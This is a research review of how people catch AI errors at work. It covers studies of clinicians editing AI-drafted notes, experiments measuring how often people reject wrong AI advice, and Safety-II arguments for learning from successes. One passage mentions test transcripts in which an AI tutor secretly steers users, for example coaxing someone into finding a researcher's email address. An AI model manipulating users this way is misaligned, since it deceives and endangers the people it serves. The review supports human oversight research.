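# Learning from successful human catches of AI errors in everyday work

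## What counts as catching an AI error

People who use AI at work often review its output before anyone acts on it, as when a doctor reads a drafted note, a journalist reads a script, or a nurse reads an order on a screen. A catch, or corrective override, occurs when the reviewer notices that the output is wrong and corrects or rejects it before it takes effect. Catches seldom leave a record, and few researchers have asked what people who catch errors do differently from those who let the same errors through.

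In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul write discharge notes for the same 50 past cases. The physicians wrote the notes first by hand and then, after an hour's break, by editing drafts from a language model that the hospital ran on its own computers. The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found one fabrication, a description of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians caught the error and removed the passage, while the least experienced left it in.

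This took place in a virtual copy of the record system, so no patient was at risk. The physicians had also written up the same case by hand earlier, which probably made the false passage easier to spot. One person missing one error is too little evidence to conclude that inexperience was the cause. The example is still unusually clear, because the researchers kept the drafts and could see who had removed what.

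### Four outcomes of a review

A reviewer can accept or reject AI output, and the output can be right or wrong, so there are four outcomes. Changing the output counts as rejecting it.

| | The AI output is right | The AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts it | Correct acceptance | Miss |
| The person rejects or changes it | False override | Catch |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a person corrects or rejects. For the imaginary splint it was five out of six. That figure means little without the false override rate, the share of right outputs that the person changes or rejects. A physician who deleted every draft and started again would catch every error, but would also discard every sound draft and lose the time the drafts saved (in Seoul, the median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32). A reviewer needs discrimination, the ability to tell wrong output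 from right, which is separate from a general readiness to override. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to justify stepping in.

Some of the edits in Seoul may also have been false overrides, removing things that were right. Three independent physicians, who did not know which note was which, scored the unedited drafts slightly higher for correctness than the edited versions, 4.45 against 4.38 out of 5. But the gap is small, the raters agreed only loosely with one another on correctness, and the difference was no longer significant when Song and colleagues counted only each rater's first look at a case.

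The table also assumes that somebody knows which outputs are wrong, which is sometimes a matter of opinion. The same audit found six drafts with something missing. Of the 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for those six cases, 21 left out the same item as the draft, so either the physicians made the same mistake as the model or the omission was hardly a mistake.

Many edits are not catches, so counting every edit as a catch gives far too high a total. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared the drafts and finished versions of 200 notes at a Californian health system, where "ambient" software listens to the visit and drafts the record. Of the 713 edits they coded, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders. They had only the text, so they could not tell why a clinician had made a change or whether the draft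 had been wrong. The team then interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). Some described catching clear errors, such as a draft that gave a patient the transplant history of the patient's spouse. Others edited to satisfy billing rules, to shorten a wordy paragraph, or to protect themselves against a lawsuit by replacing "it's not lupus" with "low suspicion for lupus".

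### The steps of a catch

To catch an AI error, a reviewer needs a reason to doubt the output, and then has to check it, conclude that the AI is wrong and act on that conclusion. The correction then has to stand. Safety researchers divide recovery from human error in a similar way. The US Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) describes informal barriers by which people detect a risky situation, understand it and correct it in time. The intensive care nurses in *Attempting to protect self and patient* also had to decide who should make the correction.

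People often miss an AI error because nothing looks wrong, so they never doubt the output. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of AI scribes, points out that a note that reads as if a clinician wrote it may discourage the scrutiny it needs. According to *For the record*, omissions are even harder to catch because the reviewer has to recognise what is missing. Outside medicine, *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) had beginners edit AI drafts of audio descriptions, which are spoken accounts of a video's pictures for blind viewers. Most of them kept some of the subtle errors, especially errors about where things were in the scene.

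People can let even glaring errors through. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), journalists, some of them professionals, filmed videos from AI scripts without fixing phrases the AI had made up. The researchers suspected that people widely assume the AI is the expert, even in fields where they are the experts themselves. This resembles what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. AHRQ, the US health department's research agency on quality of care, distinguishes it from automation complacency, which means monitoring a system poorly, often because it is so reliable. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, treats the system's design and the setting in which people use it as causes of the bias, along with the person.

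To check an AI's output, a person needs something to compare it with. A physician who was in the room, for example, knows that nobody applied a splint. This is private information, a relevant fact that the person can see and the AI cannot. Someone who handles the output later may have no such information. *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, a study of an Australian health district, reports that front-line clinicians found most of the errors that hospital software had caused, but that nurses often struggled because they had to work out what the prescriber had intended from what the system had recorded.

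A reviewer can also check an output and reach the wrong conclusion. AHRQ warns that clinicians may examine an output less thoroughly if it agrees with what they already suspect. False overrides happen at this step too, when a reviewer mistakes an unfamiliar but correct statement for an error.

Acting on an error takes authority, skill and time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on literature that sets four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (the ability to know what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. The person who spots an error doesn't have to be the one who fixes it. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) examined logs from an X-ray facility where a human worked with a team of AI agents, and found that 59–68% of corrections involved two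 or more participants in introducing, identifying or fixing the error. The human noticed a fair number of errors but made only one fix in three experiments. A study that credited only the participant who made each fix would have missed most of the human's contribution.

The last step, which is easy to forget, is making sure the correction reaches the copy other people use and isn't later overwritten. Otherwise, the correction protects nobody. Even when a catch works, it may not help the next person. Andrikopoulos (2026) writes in *Tuning the Stochastic Machine* that an expert's correction of an AI assistant "usually dies with the session", and that the same class of error then returns. This is one systems engineer's view, based on cases from their own practice.

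### Oversight as a duty

Institutions rely on these steps when they promise human oversight. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary, to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign people to the role and train them for it. Many everyday catches come from users who have no such role and happen to be reading, although one person can be both user and overseer, such as a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and also reports its failures.

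Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output. These duties apply to the main group of stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, after an extension described in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The article gives overseers the power to act on an error but does not ensure that they will notice one.

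### Catches and lucky escapes

Health care has an older term, the near miss, that overlaps with the catch and causes some confusion. *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), from the US patient-safety website PSNet, defines a near miss as an error that could have caused harm but did not, "either through early detection or sheer luck". PSNet gives the example of a nurse who hands pills to the wrong patient in a shared room. The patient sees that the pills are unfamiliar, does not take them and tells the nurse, which is a catch. If the patient had swallowed the pills and felt fine, the event would still fit the definition of a near miss, but nobody would have caught the error.

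Other bodies define a near miss differently. In Health.mil's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023), the US military health system uses "near miss", or its synonym "good catch", only for events that did not reach the patient. It classes errors that reached the patient without causing harm as no-harm events. This definition is tidier, but it also covers errors that failed to reach the patient by chance. Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024), in *Updating Eindhoven*, consulted health professionals, regulators and people from other high-risk industries and found no clear agreement on what a near miss is. For this report, the most useful scheme is one cited in *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care*, which has separate entries for "no harm, impact prevented" and "no harm, impact not prevented".

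There is evidence that supports separating caught errors from lucky escapes, in which an error reaches someone but does no harm. In *Defining near misses*, Kessels-Habraken, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2010) analysed how staff on four units of two Dutch hospitals had handled 143 errors. Staff handled errors that never reached the patient significantly differently from those that did, harmful or harmless, because they had detected the errors and taken successful countermeasures before they reached the patient. A researcher can therefore learn little about how people stop errors from studying lucky escapes.

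If the Seoul note with the imaginary splint had entered a live record and the next doctor had happened to ignore the line, a safety office might have logged a near miss, but human review would still have failed to catch the error. A reviewer can also catch an error without preventing any harm. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, report that their Amsterdam clinic's AI scribe turned the stomach drug *pantoprazole* into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care. A cardiologist who deletes that word has caught an error, but perhaps one so absurd that it would never have hurt anyone.

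### Why catches vanish

Correcting an AI error removes the evidence of it, whereas a missed error stays in the document. Many missed errors also go undiscovered, but if one causes harm, a complaint, an investigation or a lawsuit may lead back to it. The Institute of Medicine observed that such cases draw media attention and heavy spending on prevention.

Meijer and de Jong found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in the draft of a cardiology note, after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment. Outsiders know about the error only because the two wrote an article about it. Their hospital deletes the audio a week after the software produces the note. UCSF Health in San Francisco deletes its recordings within 30 days, and only the clinician can see the unedited draft. Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* reports that UCLA Health keeps recordings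 for 14 days and Microsoft's tool keeps them for up to 90. Privacy is one reason for deletion, and legal risk is another. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Flynn cautions that keeping too much AI material creates its own exposure in litigation. But the Californian health system kept enough drafts for Guo and colleagues to compare them with the final notes, so the records are lost because of policy rather than any technical limit.

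Habit also keeps people from reporting the errors they catch. In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, Hewitt and Chreim (2015) interviewed 40 staff at an Ontario hospital about safety problems they could solve on the spot. Most fixed the problem and moved on. One nurse knew that picking up the wrong bag of fluid and putting it back was supposed to be reported as a near miss, but said "we would drown in paperwork if we did that". A resident whose team had spotted a mistaken insulin injection early saw no need for a report because the patient was fine. These were human errors in a hospital with a working reporting system. Deleting a bad sentence from an AI draft is a smaller event than either, so there is less reason to expect anyone to record it.

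### Would studying them help?

In 2004, the Institute of Medicine argued for studying near misses, which are 7 to 100 times as frequent as events that harm patients. Near misses reveal where a system is weak and how people keep its failures from causing harm, and the Institute called the second kind of information underused. In AI work, a record of missed errors can show which ones get past reviewers, but not what the five physicians in Seoul looked at when they stopped believing the draft.

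Studying successful catches may not help people catch more errors. The errors that people catch may be the easy ones, in which case reviewers would learn to find what they already find. Good catchers may owe their success to years of experience that no short course can pass on. Studying misses may also be enough to suggest the remedy. If most misses concern drug doses, for example, reviewers can be told to check doses. The Institute of Medicine conceded that nobody had firmly established that near misses and accidents in health care have the same causes. In a doctoral thesis that drew on 125 articles from health care and 108 from other safety-critical industries, Woodier found no evidence that learning from near misses had improved patient safety. But Woodier also found that health care had yet to set up effective ways of managing near misses, so the idea has hardly been tested fairly.

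To answer this, researchers would first have to compare people who catch errors with people who miss the same errors given the same information, and find out what the catchers do differently. This is the approach of positive deviance, a method that looks for people who do unusually well with the same resources as their peers. Researchers would then have to teach what the catchers do, or build it into the work, and see whether other reviewers catch more new errors without rejecting more correct output. If both rates rose, the training might only have made people more suspicious. Researchers would also need to compare the results with those of an equal effort based on failures alone, since supporters of Safety-II, the view that safety work should study how things usually go right as well as why they sometimes go wrong, expect successes to add something. If reviewers trained on misses did just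 as well, there would be little reason to collect catches.

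## How often people catch wrong AI advice

Researchers measure how often people catch AI errors by giving them advice that is wrong in a known share of cases and checking which errors they catch. Seven experiments from 2025 and 2026 used this method or a similar one, on tasks ranging from pricing used cars to rating patients in intensive care. In most of the experiments that counted catches, people failed to catch more than half of the errors. Few of the researchers looked closely at differences between individuals, although any study of people who are good at catching errors has to start with those differences.

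### Advice in view from the start

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, showed 240 people in Germany and Austria 16 used-car adverts each and asked whether the price was reasonable or too high. All the participants had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none was a professional dealer. Each advert came with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three independent car experts had decided the right answers, and the researchers picked the adverts so that the model was wrong about a quarter of them.

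Participants who saw only the model's overall verdict rejected it in 43.8% of the cases in which it was wrong. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone, a written explanation, or both of these additions. Those who saw both additions rejected only 35.4% of wrong verdicts. They also rejected fewer correct verdicts, 22.6% against 32.2%, so the added information seems to have made people more likely to agree with the model whether or not it was right. Their accuracy was higher, at 66.9% against 61.8%, because the model was right more often than they were, but accepting every verdict would have given an accuracy of 75%.

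When Mishra and colleagues pooled the four groups, showing the separate verdicts significantly lowered the catch rate, from 41.9% to 35.8%. Without pooling, chance could explain the difference in catch rates across the groups.

For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected exam questions, reading tests, fact-finding puzzles and transcripts of AI assistants that might be deceiving their users, then selected the questions on which the model GPT-5-mini was least confident. Forty-six lay raters answered these questions with access to the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. The model's own answer was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions the researchers analysed.

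The raters adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The second figure overstates the problem. Of those adopted suggestions, 22% were correct, presumably because the model's main answer could be wrong while one of its two suggestions was right. The questions were also very hard. Raters without AI help got only 19.3% of the same 76 questions right, compared with 24.6% for those who saw the suggestions. Raters who rejected the suggestions were right only 28.9% of the time, since a person can correctly doubt an answer without having a better one.

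Wrong AI advice can also lead people to misjudge cases they would judge well on their own. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested AI help for nurses in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. As they explain in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed 10 past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted risk of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or with both the prediction and the notes.

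Nurses did 53–67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses found easy on their own, but when shown a misleading prediction, nurses mistook emergencies for routine cases and vice versa. Morey and colleagues think this happened because the prediction changed how nurses thought about the patient, not because nurses were lazy or decided to leave the work to the AI. The scores are based on how well nurses' ratings separated emergencies from other cases, so they can't be converted into a catch rate.

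### Finished drafts and grades

Reviewing finished work is closer to what many people now do with AI in their jobs. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) describes a simulation in which physicians checked AI-drafted replies to patients. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the drafts that contained errors, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors. Together, these figures imply that about 20 physicians took part and that around three quarters of them missed the error the group handled worst.

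This result doesn't show whether the physicians trusted the drafts because an AI had written them or would have skimmed a colleague's drafts just as quickly. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, separated these explanations. They gave teachers in Greece the same student work with a wrong grade and told each teacher, at random, that either a fellow teacher or an AI had set the grade. They also varied whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient.

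The online magazine Silicon Canals, which puts the number of teachers at 1,339, describes the harsh case. Four of the exercise's five parts are ticked, so the work deserves an eight, but the grade beside it is five. A teacher could see the mistake by adding up the marks.

Goulas and colleagues then measured the gap between each teacher's revised grade and the correct one. After a harsh grade, this gap was 22% larger among teachers who believed an AI had set the original grade. After a lenient grade, the gap did not differ significantly between the two labels. The teachers credited the harsh AI with more ability and responsibility, which accounted for over half of the effect. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The title of Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*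 (2026) suggests that teachers who say they distrust AI may still not correct its mistakes.

The 22% is a comparison between two groups of teachers, so we can't tell from it how many in either group left the five uncorrected. It does show that the same easily checked error can be harder to catch when people think it came from an AI, depending on the direction of the error.

### Answering before seeing the advice

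In two of the experiments, people gave an answer before they saw the AI's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from a nine-country survey. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Most of the time they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to an AI or a human analyst, and made it right or wrong at random.

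In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the question, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets switched to wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. These figures look far better than the results for car prices or patient messages, but they count only people who changed their minds. They leave out people who had already misidentified the aircraft and then missed the error in AI advice that agreed with them.

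Kahn and colleagues also conclude that people rejected right advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice (44.4% versus 3.9% among the cadets, and 45.1% versus 9.0% among the public). This finding is probably much weaker than it looks, because the cadets' 229 rejections most likely include many by cadets who had already given the right answer and saw no reason to change it. The percentages appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those. If so, the cadets rejected right advice in almost nine in ten of the rounds in which they received it, which is hard to believe of people who had scored 77% during practice.

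*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two tournaments for 23 skilled, experienced trivia players in nine teams. Before each round, every team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. On one type of question, the players agreed on a first guess, read both AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The first guess was right 42.8% of the time and an AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time, but the final answer was right 81.7% of the time.

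The teams gave up a right answer on an AI's advice in only 1.7% of the cases in which they had started out right. They passed up a right AI answer in 3.9% of the cases in which it could have helped. Only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both AIs' suggestions.

That last figure is not a catch rate, since much of the time at least one of the AIs was right. At least one had the right answer in 77.6% of cases, and both were wrong in the other 22.4%. Because the teams' final score was 81.7%, they must have been right when both AIs were wrong in at least 4.1% of all cases, and they can have overruled both in at most 7.7%. So these experts rejected a pair of wrong answers between 18% and 34% of the time, no more often than the car buyers rejected a single wrong verdict.

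### Why the rates differ

How often people catch wrong advice depends partly on how much work it takes to check. Xu and colleagues read through individual questions and concluded that suggestions helped people when they were easy to check, such as when a suggestion pointed a rater to the right passage of a long story. On tedious problems, raters used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut and skipped reasoning they could have done themselves. In a separate comparison of the AI with people working unaided, every fact-finding question that the people got right and the model got wrong could be looked up directly, without chaining several facts together.

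How often people catch AI errors also depends on the kind of error. In transcripts where an AI tutor was secretly steering a user, people noticed social tricks that the model missed, such as coaxing someone into finding a researcher's email address. The model did better with technical threats such as disguised links. A reviewer may therefore catch one kind of AI error often and another rarely, even within a single task.

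But an easy check doesn't help people who see no need for it. The Greek teachers only had to add up some marks, but many seem not to have checked because they had no doubts. Mishra and colleagues make a related point about the explanations given to car buyers, which described how the system had reached its verdict but contained no new evidence about the car. A reader can find such an explanation satisfying and be no closer to knowing whether it is true.

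People are also likely to become less careful with an AI that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The same people also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overestimated how good their own information was.

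The experiments show no simple effect of the model's accuracy on how often people reject wrong advice. The model was right on 75% of the car adverts and only 38% of Xu and colleagues' hard questions, yet people rejected wrong advice around four times in ten in both. This may be a coincidence, because the tasks were so different. People may also be unable to adjust to an accuracy they can't observe, since the car buyers never learned which of their answers were right.

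In the Seoul discharge notes, which came from a real tool, the auditors found one fabrication in 50 drafts. A reviewer who sees errors that rarely has much less reason to stay alert than someone in an experiment where every fourth verdict is wrong. If the 2016 review is right, catch rates from experiments like these may be too optimistic for everyday work.

People who answer a question before seeing the AI's advice have something to compare it with. The trivia teams, for example, kept 98% of their right answers after seeing the AIs' suggestions. But none of the seven experiments randomly assigned some people to answer first and others to see the advice first, so the players' knowledge may explain their success more than answering first does.

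It also helps only people who have a view of their own. On about half of the trivia questions, the team had no guess or little confidence in its guess. In those cases it took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was wrong more than a quarter of the time. Members of the public in the aircraft experiment were probably in a similar position, since they scored 52% in practice on a choice between two options, little better than chance.

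An early answer can even keep people from accepting a correct one. When a trivia team had guessed wrong and one of its two AIs agreed with the guess, the team failed to accept the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own right answer more than 10% of the time, several times the usual rate.

Seeing agreement also made the car buyers less likely to catch wrong advice. Their catch rate fell from 37.5% to 25.0% when the display showed that the verdict from the photographs matched the verdict from the specifications. When the two verdicts conflicted, showing them barely changed the catch rate, which was 46.2% without them and 46.7% with them. Mishra and colleagues had arranged the adverts so that the overall advice was equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was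 right. Both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

Other cues vary in usefulness. Trivia teams that chose an answer by the AIs' confidence scores were right only 52.3% of the time. Explanations that pointed to specific clues in the question were more useful, and teams given one were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. Adding highlighted vital signs to a misleading prediction made no significant difference for the nurses.

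Having information the AI lacks could help people more than any of these cues. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists did better on average when they had background information unavailable to the AI, but not when they saw the AI's predictions. Most of the seven experiments gave people little or no information that the AI had not seen, so the results may understate what a nurse at the bedside or a teacher who knows the pupil can catch.

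### Whether some people are better at it

Learning from the people who catch the most AI errors makes sense only if they are reliably better than others, not just lucky. In the car experiment, the most direct test of this, Mishra and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in accuracy came from the person and how much from the advert. The person's share was practically zero, while accuracy varied a great deal between adverts.

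A rough calculation gives the same answer. With 16 adverts each and an average accuracy of about 64%, luck alone would give people's scores a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The actual figure was 11.5, so whoever came top in that experiment was probably just lucky.

There are two reasons not to generalise from this. The participants were ordinary car buyers doing an unfamiliar task for 17 minutes without feedback, so differences in skill were unlikely to show. The calculation also measures overall accuracy, which depends on false overrides as well as catches. Each participant saw only about four wrong verdicts, far too few to estimate anyone's catch rate. But when the advice was wrong, participants who knew more about cars were somewhat more likely to override it, with the odds rising by about 18% for each standard deviation of expertise.

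Elsewhere, experience and skill are poor predictors of who will catch wrong AI advice. Monash Business School reports that the Greek teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate qualifications or described themselves as confident with technology. The younger teachers may have challenged it less because they had less teaching experience, but a school might look for the other two traits when choosing somebody to oversee its AI. Morey and colleagues write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. In the aircraft experiment, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it did not predict who would switch to wrong advice.

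Gor and colleagues found that a team's skill at trivia did not predict its skill at using AI. Some strong teams trusted the AIs too little and some weak ones trusted them too much, while middling teams struck the best balance. The study had only nine teams, so this is a hint at most. If it holds up, an organisation's best specialists may not be the right people to show everyone how to catch AI errors.

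The clearest difference between groups is that cadets switched to wrong advice less than half as often as the public, even after Kahn and colleagues allowed for practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to the public.

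The researchers suggest that military training explains the cadets' apparent advantage, but they can't show it. West Point selects its students, the participants volunteered for a little course credit, and they did the task in 2025, three years after the public did. Even if the group's advantage is real, the results don't identify the best cadets. Each participant saw only about one piece of wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, so a cadet who resisted it may have been no better than the others.

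The published results for the physicians in the messaging simulation and the raters in Xu and colleagues' study are averages, so readers can't tell from them whether some people caught nearly every error or each person caught a different few by chance. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people many wrong outputs on more than one occasion and see whether the same people caught the most errors each time.

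The trivia tournaments came closest to this, because Gor and colleagues followed the teams over several rounds. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. Teams had also learned which AIs to choose as teammates, only from what they saw in play, so better AIs may account for some of the gain.

The trivia players were slower to act on what they had learned. On another type of question, where an AI could answer for the team without asking, players could silence it for the rest of the game. Silencing the AI gained points for eight of the nine teams, but 73% of these decisions came later than ideal. Unlike the car buyers, the trivia players could see the AIs succeed and fail during the game, which many people who review AI output at work never get to do.

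## Whether successes teach more than failures

Safety specialists have traditionally learned from accidents by looking for what went wrong and trying to remove the cause. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls this approach Safety-I and proposes adding Safety-II, the study of why everyday work usually goes well. On this view, an organisation that wants people to catch more AI errors should study the ones they already catch. The evidence on whether people learn more from successes than from failures comes from soldiers, surgeons, firefighters and rocket makers, not from people who work with AI.

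### The argument for studying what goes right

*Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) applies Hollnagel's argument to flying. Designers can't foresee every situation, so pilots and air traffic controllers constantly adjust what they do, and their actual work differs from what the rulebook describes. An analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports found that only 12.4% kept fully to the published path and altitudes for their arrival. Some of the others may have been avoiding storms, but the flight data don't record the pilots' reasons.

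An investigator who sees such adjustments only when they end in an accident is likely to conclude that people are the problem. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of Uber, which once planned a network of air taxis. The company noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that it would be safest to make the aircraft fully autonomous as quickly as possible. But accident records leave out the accidents that pilots prevent, so Uber could not use them to tell what it would lose by removing pilots.

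Successes also supply evidence faster. Fatal airline accidents are so rare that a safety improvement can take up to six years to show in the statistics. Safe flights happen every day, but the industry collects little information about what people do during them. Pilots and controllers told the NASA team that they see handling routine disturbances as part of the job, which discourages them from reporting it. The Ontario hospital staff who fixed problems and moved on felt much the same.

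Holbrook and colleagues describe Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary. Their complaint is that aviation bases its decisions almost entirely on failures.

### The NASA calculation

In the NASA webinar *Why Didn’t They Just Follow the Procedure?*, Barshi (2025) estimates the number of successes that accident investigators don't see, and refers the audience to a 2021 paper by Holbrook for the calculation. Jets made 244 million departures worldwide from 2007 to 2016, of which 388 ended in accidents. Researchers have implicated human error in up to 80% of accidents, which would be up to about 310 of the 388. According to a 2013 working group on cockpit automation, pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights, which comes to about 48.8 million flights.

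| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to human action | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Not attributed to human action | 195,199,690 | 78 |

For every accident that involved human error, pilots managed a malfunction on about 157,000 flights (the first number in the top row divided by the second).

Pilots managed about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident involving human error, but that ratio doesn't show how many accidents they prevented. Many of the malfunctions may have been minor, and nobody knows how many would have brought down the aircraft if the pilots had done nothing. If one in 10,000 would have, pilots prevented about 4,900 accidents, or 16 for every accident involving human error. If one in a million would have, they prevented about 49, far fewer than the 310 in which error played a part.

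The calculation also counts successes and failures by different standards. An intervention counts as a success even if little depended on it, but an error counts as a failure only if the flight ended in an accident. Flights with harmless pilot errors, of which there must be a great many, are counted as safe.

Barshi divides the number of safe flights by the number of accidents to get an even larger ratio, 628,865 to one, and considers it closer to operational reality. But this counts every flight on which nothing went wrong as a success of human skill, so the ratio shows only how rare accidents are.

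Only one flight in about 629,000 ended in an accident, so anyone who learns about pilots from accidents alone sees a tiny and unrepresentative sample. The other flights aren't necessarily more instructive, because millions of routine interventions may teach the same few lessons, while a single crash can reveal a fault that nobody suspected. To find out which teaches more, researchers have to compare what people do after studying each.

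### Adding successes to the review

Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, came close to a direct test with 98 soldiers on a navigation course in an elite Israeli unit. In each exercise, a soldier memorised a route and walked it alone, trying to reach about five points as quickly as possible without looking at a map. A commander then reviewed the exercise with the soldier for about 15 minutes. Commanders in one company asked only about failures, as the unit usually did, while those in the other also asked about the decisions that had led to successes.

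Over the next three exercises, which became harder each day, the average score rose from 46.4 to 76.4 in the company that reviewed both successes and failures, and from 54.4 to 71.3 in the company that reviewed only failures. The reviews took about the same time in both companies, so extra attention from the commanders probably doesn't explain the difference.

Ellis and Davidi also interviewed ten soldiers from each company about one success and one failure, and counted the causes they gave for each. Before the reviews began, soldiers in both companies gave about seven causes for a failure and four for a success. A week later, soldiers who had reviewed both successes and failures gave about seven causes for a success, while the others still gave four. People seem to think much less about why something went well than about why it went badly, unless someone asks them to.

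The difference in scores is weaker evidence than it first appears. Ellis and Davidi had to assign whole companies, so they were comparing two groups with different commanders. The company that improved more had started lower, which left it more room to improve. Going by the test statistic in the paper, the difference in improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The army also refused to let a company review only its successes, so the experiment could show at most that reviewing successes adds something to reviewing failures.

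### Whose failure it is

People may learn differently from their own failures and from other people's. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) covers 71 surgeons in Massachusetts and 6,516 heart bypass operations over ten years. The surgeons were learning a new technique that let them operate without stopping the heart. The researchers counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards, and adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses and for lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

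Surgeons' patients did better as the surgeons accumulated successes and worse as they accumulated failures. A one-standard-deviation increase in a surgeon's own successes was associated with a 46% improvement in outcomes, and the same increase in failures was associated with a 76% decline. Failures by other surgeons at the same hospital were associated with a 37.5% improvement, although the evidence for this was weaker. Other surgeons' successes made no detectable difference.

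KC and colleagues explain this by how people assign blame. Surgeons may blame their own failures on bad luck and learn nothing from them, but blame a colleague's failures on mistakes that they themselves can avoid. This is plausible, but the researchers had no data on what the surgeons thought or which of their colleagues' cases they knew about.

Death is also a crude measure of failure, since a patient can die after a faultless operation or survive a poor one. Only about 3% of the patients died, an average of roughly three per surgeon. If a surgeon began taking on sicker patients in ways the records didn't capture, past and future deaths would both rise, whatever the surgeon had learned.

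Experiments can remove differences in skill and luck. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reports five studies in which 1,674 people answered questions with only two possible answers, then learned whether they had been right. People told they were wrong could work out the right answer as surely as those told they were right. In *Oops!*, Eskreis-Winkler describes one version in which more than 300 telemarketers answered ten questions about customer service.

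Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach found, using a later test, that people had learned less from being wrong than from being right. But people learned as much from others' failures as from others' successes. The researchers conclude that failing threatens people's self-esteem, so they stop paying attention.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, found it in two experiments with 260 people each, and *Learning from failure* (2024) reports it in three more. In the study by Keith and colleagues, participants could earn 50 cents for each right answer on the test, and those told they were right in the first round did much better than those told they were wrong. When the researchers described the same payment as losing 50 cents for each wrong answer, the gap shrank and was no longer statistically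 significant. Telling people the correct answer also narrowed the gap, but chance could explain that change.

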